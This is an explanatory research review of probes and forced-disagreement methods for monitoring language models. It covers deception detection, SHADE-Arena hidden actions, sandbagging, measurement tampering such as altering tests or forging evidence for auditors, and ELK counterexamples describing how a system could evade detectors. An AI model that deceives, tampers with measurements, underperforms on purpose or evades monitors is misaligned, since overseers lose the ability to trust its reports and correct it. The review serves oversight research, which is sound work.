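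Changing the probe made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data, and a small neural network did about as badly on the rewritten prompts as a linear classifier. Yet three of the language models, when asked directly, classified at least 96.5% of prompts in each dataset correctly. These models could recognize harm, but the probes' training data contained no harmless prompts that used the harmful template, so a probe could fit the data by detecting phrasing instead of harm.

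Training probes on safe prompts that contain alarming words seems to help. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which includes such prompts by design. On XSTest, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in area under the ROC curve. On another dataset, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

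David and Fomin changed the activations given to the probe. They appended an instruction asking the language model to classify the prompt, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the area under the curve by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well for Llama and Gemma, so their gains did not depend on naming the right concept.

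### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks under several distribution shifts. These included traffic from a different Google product, conversations with several turns, and harmful requests placed before, after or among large code repositories. The attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000.

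A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight. It first passes each token's activation $x_j$ through a small shared network to get $y_j$, then computes

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h\cdot y_j)\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h\cdot y_j)} .$$

Each of the $H$ heads has a learned query $q_h$, which determines how much weight a token gets, and a learned value vector $v_h$, which determines what the token contributes to the score.

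Attention reduces the dilution but doesn't prevent it in very long prompts. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, and one head gives each of them $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. The passage gets 60% of the head's weight in a 5,000-token prompt, but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

The probe Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A related design, MultiMax, takes each head's highest value across all tokens.

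| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Ten-token windows, 10 heads | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Ten-token windows, 20 heads | 5.2% | 1.0% | 32.1% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

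On long inputs, a better architecture helped nearly as much as better data. Adding long inputs to the training set fixed the attention probe's failures on them, but training then took 22 times the resources. Ten-token windows achieved nearly as much with short training inputs alone. Neither change fixed the failures on multi-turn conversations. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks in new multi-turn conversations, even though the training set already included conversations of this kind. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied data, though their main results isolate the effect of the data only for input length.

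They also trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error, which helped only slightly for most designs. Another seed often did much better on the test data, so selecting by validation error missed good probes among the candidates.

A probe with several heads can still rely on one feature, because the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the sum of the heads, with no penalty for similarity. Two heads with the same query are equivalent to one head with value $v_1+v_2$, and two heads with different queries may find the same cue in different parts of the text. High attention entropy likewise does not ensure that a model uses many cues. Doubling the heads in the selected design raised its weighted test error from 2.64% to 2.74%. With MultiMax, using 20 heads raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 7.8% to 82.1%, probably because each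 head adds the most extreme value among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### More training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to fix probes through their data, a set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. The transcripts are labeled by whether they contain a statement that the language model should know is false. The researchers balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

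They also used a method that partly cancels topic and format cues. After each transcript, they added a question, such as whether the model answered truthfully, and computed the probe's score with the reply "Yes" and again with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the topic contributes equally to both.

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which a language-model agent performs an ordinary task while following hidden instructions to do something else. Agent transcripts differ greatly from most of the training data, but the best probe detected the hidden actions with an area under the curve of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, four probe designs of very different complexity scored within 0.05 of each other. The gap was wider on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, where two designs that combine many layers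 and tokens scored 0.98 and an average of separate linear probes on six layers scored 0.89.

Performance was still improving at the full size of the training set. This is evidence that more data would help, but not that more varied data would, because every smaller sample also drew equally from all 28 families. An experiment that varied the number of families would be more informative about variety.

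In another test, two language models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one denial was true. The transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995. Topic and format cannot explain that result, so probes do not inherently rely on the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found.

Adding negative examples can improve a probe on the kind of data it was trained on but make it worse on other data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using emails, with 1 to 10 positive examples, then tested them on both emails and text messages. Using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.093 on emails but lowered it by 0.031 on text messages. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives lowered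 recall on text messages by 0.059. Training on many harmless emails teaches a probe what harmless emails look like, which may not help it classify text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 hurt, apparently because the probes overfitted to the generator's style, which was a new spurious cue.

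### Choosing which directions a probe may use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restrict the probe instead of enlarging its training set. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B could lie, and tested them on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model acts as a trader who may hide the use of inside information, either in a report or when asked to confirm it. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

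The method starts with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the training activations and orders them by how much the activations vary along them. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components, then looked for a small subset on which a probe trained on the role-playing data would transfer. They compared two ways of choosing it:

1. A greedy search adds whichever component most improves results on labeled examples from the new test. This shows what is possible, but requires data that a developer may not have.
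2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, receives the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describes the contrast, and rates how likely it is to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the top observed rating in both of two runs.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
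| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the first test and 25% on the second. The third test, confirming insider trading, left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

The greedy search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. Using the same number of highest-variance components matched its results only on the easy third test. Using the same number of components that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily did only about as well as using all activations. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new data also failed on underperformance, where transfer fell below chance. A component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both settings and still lead to wrong classifications if high values indicate honesty in one setting and deception in the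 other.

In this experiment, using fewer features made probes more robust, provided they were the right ones. When features are completely correlated, choosing the right ones requires outside knowledge, which GPT-5-mini's ratings provide. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one language model and 231 training responses, and the main comparisons don't include random sets of 19 components, which would show how often a random choice works as well. The ratings were also fallible. GPT-5-mini gave only 3 out of 10 to a component it described as medical-leave language versus project updates, but the greedy search chose that component for two of the three tests.

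New directions in activation space improve a probe only if they are selected well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. On eight datasets with distribution shift, these probes often generalized worse than ordinary logistic regression.

### Trials of orthogonal probes

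The gradient of a linear probe is its weight vector, so penalizing gradient alignment would push several probes towards orthogonal weights. Few researchers have tried this on language models. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained ensembles of probes with an orthogonality penalty and found that increasing their size from 16 to 128 probes brought no significant improvement, but it did not test whether the ensembles resist accidental shifts.

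Other studies fit orthogonal probes one at a time, removing each probe's direction from the activations before fitting the next, much as Morwani and colleagues do. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to count the directions that reveal whether a language model is arguing for a wrong answer. They found about 20 in a three-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. They did not test the probes on shifted data, so the directions could represent many different cues or many copies of a few.

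*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested the sequential method on four kinds of lies unlike the training data. The method averaged 0.47 across these tests and two layers, the same as ordinary logistic regression and slightly worse than guessing. A probe limited to two chosen directions scored 0.48. Probes trained on each test's own kind of data averaged 0.93, though they used activations from a follow-up question. On one test, where models falsely deny knowing how to do something dangerous, both logistic regression and the sequential method scored between 0.13 and 0.15, so removing the first direction had not led to a cue that worked.

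The encouraging results come from experiments on images. *Project and Probe* (2023) learns a set of orthogonal features, then trains a probe on them with a few labels from the new data. It beat ordinary probing when those labels were scarce. As with forced disagreement, the labels determine which features the probe uses. Morwani and colleagues prove that their method makes a second classifier use different features from the first, but the proof covers only a simplified model of the data.

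As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which orthogonality made language-model probes more robust to accidental shifts.

### Why orthogonal probes can share a cue

Orthogonality is a fact about weights, while shared errors depend on outputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes with weights $u$ and $v$ is

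$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma u)(v^\top\Sigma v)}} .$$

Orthogonal probes, whose weight vectors satisfy $u^\top v=0$, have uncorrelated scores only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction. For example, suppose two entries of the activation vector each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Two probes that each read a different one of these entries are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

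Probes with very different weights can be equally good at the same task. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different samples of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights, even though the task and its cues were the same.

Requiring the probes' errors to be uncorrelated does not solve the problem of redundant storage either. Suppose that in training, harmful prompts are always about hacking and harmless ones never are. Two entries of the activation vector encode the topic and a third encodes harm. Each equals 1 or −1 plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads any one of these entries is right 97.7% of the time in training. The table shows what happens when a developer averages two of the entries and the link between topic and harm then reverses.

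| Entries read by the two probes | Cosine of weights | Correlation of errors in training | Accuracy of average in training | Accuracy after the topic reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and topic | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Topic and harm | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |

Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two pairs. After the shift, averaging the two topic probes lowers accuracy below the 2.3% that each would get alone, because averaging removes noise and leaves a more precise measurement of the wrong cue.

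Such redundancy can arise in many places in a large language model, because each layer adds to the existing vector and probes on different layers can read the same stored cue. To tell the pairs in the table apart, a developer needs prompts whose topic doesn't match whether they are harmful, such as harmless questions about hacking. With enough of these prompts, the developer could simply add them to the training set, as Devbunova did with the rewritten requests, and train a single probe.

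## Forced disagreement on oversight tasks

Forced disagreement is meant for developers who have examples where two cues conflict but can label few or none of them. Researchers appear to have tried it on only two problems that resemble oversight: identifying the goal behind an agent's rewards, and detecting when an AI system has faked evidence of success. Both trials used ACE, which trains two heads to disagree on the unlabeled examples where they are already most likely to disagree.

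### Two goals that earn the same reward

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

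The agent had learned to go right. It got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a policy that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

To collect the unlabeled examples that ACE needed, Armstrong and colleagues had the agent explore 50 of the new levels, moving mostly right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. The agent received no reward there. Each example combined two successive images of the game with a gray bar that encoded the agent's action. From these examples and the labeled ones, ACE produced two reward functions that each fit the training rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

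A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two functions. For a second agent, a human gave one bit of feedback by choosing between two images, one that scored highly under each function. This agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, with the function corresponding to the chosen image as its reward.

| Agent | Reward used on the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
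|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | None | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | None | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent | Average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one human choice | The coin function | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than four-fold improvement, based on each agent's lead over random movement (16.2 points for the ACE agent and 3.6 for the ordinary one). The direct gain over ordinary training is 12.6 points, and the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without results for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from a poor reward function rather than brief training or well-guarded coins. The paper also doesn't compare ACE with DivDis, or with two reward functions trained without any pressure to disagree. Still, the ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed,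 which an agent whose only goal was to go right would not do.

Two of the five authors, including the first, worked for Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. The paper calls the algorithm "proprietary" and does not give its loss, so outsiders could not have repeated the experiment from the description. Daniels and colleagues published a loss two years later but did not test it on CoinRun.

CoinRun is also an easier case than monitoring. An agent can often pursue both the coin and the right-hand end in the same level, so the prudent policy gives up little. A monitor, by contrast, has to either pass or flag each input, and averaging two confident heads that disagree doesn't settle which. Choosing between the reward functions in CoinRun was easy too, because anyone can see in an image whether the agent has reached the coin.

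### Detecting false measurements

People often can't see an outcome directly and have to rely on measurements, which an AI system may be able to corrupt. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the code. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem.

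In the simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. Code belonging to a "protector" and then a "robber" changes the vault, and three print statements measure the result by printing the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description that should include the word "Diamond". The detector has to tell whether the diamond is still there.

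In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass. All three measurements correctly indicate that the diamond is still there, so the program is a real positive. In another, the protector inserts a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, so the program is a fake positive.

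The training data have two parts. The 5,000 trusted programs use only simple actions, chosen so that the measurements always match the truth. The 20,000 untrusted programs also use harder actions, some of which tamper with the measurements. The developer has the measurements for both parts but doesn't know which untrusted positives are fake.

| Untrusted programs | Diamond in the vault | Measurements | Share |
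|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | Yes | All positive | 40% |
| Fake positives | No | All positive | 10% |
| Negatives | No | All negative | 35% |
| Inconsistent | Almost always no | Mixed | 15% |

"The diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" are therefore completely correlated cues in the trusted data. In the untrusted data, nearly all the examples where they conflict are fake positives, so the mix rate is about 10%.

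Roger and colleagues evaluate a detector by its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on positives alone, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. A working monitor also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not require. For the diamond programs, the researchers chose a threshold by fitting two bell curves to the unlabeled scores, aiming to let through 5% of fake positives. One of their best detectors let through 3.8%.

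That detector used probing for evidence of tampering, which relies on failed attempts to tamper. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then train a probe on its activations to distinguish programs whose measurements disagree from trusted ones. They hope the probe will also respond to tampering that fooled all three measurements.

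A second dataset contains stories written by GPT-4 in which an AI system must reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analyzing the transactions. In some stories the AI system plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged copy of the website.

### How ACE and DivDis performed

Daniels and colleagues tested both methods on these two datasets, using the code model CodeGen-350M for the diamond programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, so ACE's lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate was almost exactly right.

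Probing for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE's AUROC was within 0.01 of that on the diamond programs. On the stories, ACE clearly beat two simple baselines: a probe trained only on trusted data and a prediction of whether all the measurements would be positive. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

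A difference of 0.01 matters more this close to the maximum. A detector at 0.985 puts 1.5% of pairs of real and fake positives in the wrong order, while one at 0.975 would misorder 2.5%, or two thirds more.

Roger and colleagues had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the models they trained to predict measurements differed slightly from the original ones, but they don't rule out a more substantial cause, and they warn against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones. The unexplained difference on the stories is 0.10, while ACE came within 0.01 of probing on the diamond programs.

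ACE and DivDis treated the untrusted examples as unlabeled, whereas probing for evidence of tampering requires their measurements. This makes ACE's result more impressive, but ACE may have benefited from those measurements indirectly. The benchmark's probing methods start from a language model already trained to predict measurements on both trusted and untrusted data, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the ACE heads did too.

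### A one-way conflict helps

Tampering in these datasets makes measurements positive when the true outcome is negative, and measurements are rarely negative when the true outcome is positive. ACE can therefore drop one of its two loss terms. The remaining term trains the first head to predict "no diamond" and the second to predict "measurements positive" on the same examples.

This also removes the selection stage. The head that outputs "no" wherever the two heads disagree is the tampering detector, so nobody has to label untrusted examples to choose it. In a real case, the developer may be unable to get such labels because they don't know when tampering happened.

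DivDis had no such advantage, since its penalty favors heads whose answers are independent. With the proportions in the table, counting every inconsistent program as one without a diamond, independent heads would disagree on 50% of the untrusted programs. The correct heads disagree on 10%, and their mutual information is

$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 0.42 ,$$

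whereas the penalty is lowest at zero. DivDis may have done reasonably well anyway because AUROC depends only on ranking. A head that wrongly answers "no diamond" for many real positives can still score well if it is even more confident about the fake ones.

### Harder data give the heads other reasons to disagree

The untrusted examples, even those without tampering, are harder than the trusted ones throughout. The difference is especially clear in the stories, because Roger and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the trusted ones in very simple English.

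Suppose 1,000 untrusted programs include 400 real positives and 100 fake ones. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 programs on which the heads should disagree. If the second head follows the measurements, the first can reach zero loss by confidently predicting "no diamond" for any 100 of the 500 positives. Those could be the 100 with the least familiar code, so the first head need not track the diamond at all. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the shift may make such disagreement more likely, and suggest combining ACE with methods that make a model's representations of the two kinds of data more alike.

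ACE's high AUROC on the diamond programs doesn't rule this out. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, without any information about which positives were fake. It still ranked real positives above fake ones with an AUROC of 0.91. So unfamiliarity is a good sign of tampering in this dataset, though it might not be in one where honest programs are just as unfamiliar.

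The test set has a related limitation, which is that readers can't tell from the scores whether ACE recovered a head that tracks the diamond or one that tracks tampering. Roger and colleagues left out the programs that would have separated the two, in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They excluded these programs because a developer could use either kind of detector to remove the incentive to tamper, and that choice is sensible for a benchmark.

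Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an AI system skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The benchmark's other two datasets would be a natural place to test this, because they contain no strong evidence of failed attempts. The task in the first is to judge whether a text meets a condition, and in the second, whether a function that passes its tests is correct. Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines on the first but did much worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On the second, no method clearly improved on the baselines. The 2025 experiments used neither dataset. A poor result on them would be hard to interpret, though, since the language models could not predict the measurements well.

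Training against a detector could make traces rarer too. A policy penalized for inconsistent measurements would learn to avoid producing them, which would leave the probing method with fewer examples. Neither study tested this. Both used fixed examples, and no AI system was trying to evade the detector.

### Counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center

The diamond comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond, using a model that predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The developers add an output head, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge.

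At least two reporters fit these labels perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. They give different answers only when tampering would fool a person, and the training set contains no such cases. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies those mistakes.

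Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. The Center later ran a contest for proposals and published its objections to the main types of proposal. Several of these objections apply to forced disagreement.

One type of proposal rewards a reporter for varied answers, because the direct translator gives different answers for two situations that look the same on camera, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a reporter could create variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. ACE has the same loophole.

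Many entrants replied that the answers should also have to help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Purely random answers would be little help. The Center first responded that a reporter could hide useful information in its phrasing. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Center then argued that a reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check. It conceded that this assumption was substantially more pessimistic and gave those proposals prizes.

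Another proposal comes closer to training a diverse set of models. Each reporter receives a random part of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some will receive enough to determine the truth but not enough to simulate a person. This fails if simulating a person takes far fewer activations than determining the truth, because almost any subset that allows an honest answer would then also allow a simulated one. Cleverer ways of choosing the subsets might help, but the Center expects the same objection to apply.

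Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the human simulator can need less computation than a reporter that answers truthfully. A robber rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is possible to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A penalty on computation could therefore favor the human simulator, which can stop at that point.

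Two heads could also disagree without either being honest, for instance if one simulated a hurried observer and the other a careful one. The Alignment Research Center raises a similar problem for proposals that train on increasingly careful human judgments, where a reporter might learn to imitate a slightly better judge instead of reporting the truth. Extra cameras might not solve the selection problem either. The Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers cameras that people can consult but that the model is never asked to predict. A reporter might infer that the cameras exist, predict what they will show, and answer as a person with access to all the footage would. It would pass every check the person could make but fail to report tampering that doesn't show up on any camera.

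The same post includes an objection to the idea that successful tampering resembles failed tampering, which is the basis for probing for evidence of tampering. An AI system could commit in advance to its next 50,000 actions and install a device that cuts its own power if it deviates from them. Any small change to the plan would then result in no tampering, so there would be no near misses to learn from.

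The Center says these failures are possible but does not claim they are likely. Roger and colleagues speculate that tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, because it must make several measurements agree and failed attempts may leave evidence. The experiments also give some reason to doubt the random-answer objection in practice. ACE's heads did not disagree arbitrarily, or their AUROC would have been near 0.5, and the image classifiers that Benoit and colleagues trained also learned orderly rules. A second head that learns some other regularity, such as whether code is unfamiliar, seems a more realistic danger than one that answers at random.

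The Center also sees value in the aim of forced disagreement. It dismisses training many reporters and keeping those that agree, because this helps only if some are direct translators, and even then agreement may favor human simulators. But it adds that getting even one direct translator into the set would achieve most of the goal.

Neither experiment tests whether forced disagreement can do this when people are fooled. Anyone can recognize the coin, and a careful reader of a diamond program could work out whether the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues note that simply asking a capable language model would solve at least some of their datasets. They trained detectors instead because they expect such a model to answer with what people would believe when a case is beyond human understanding.
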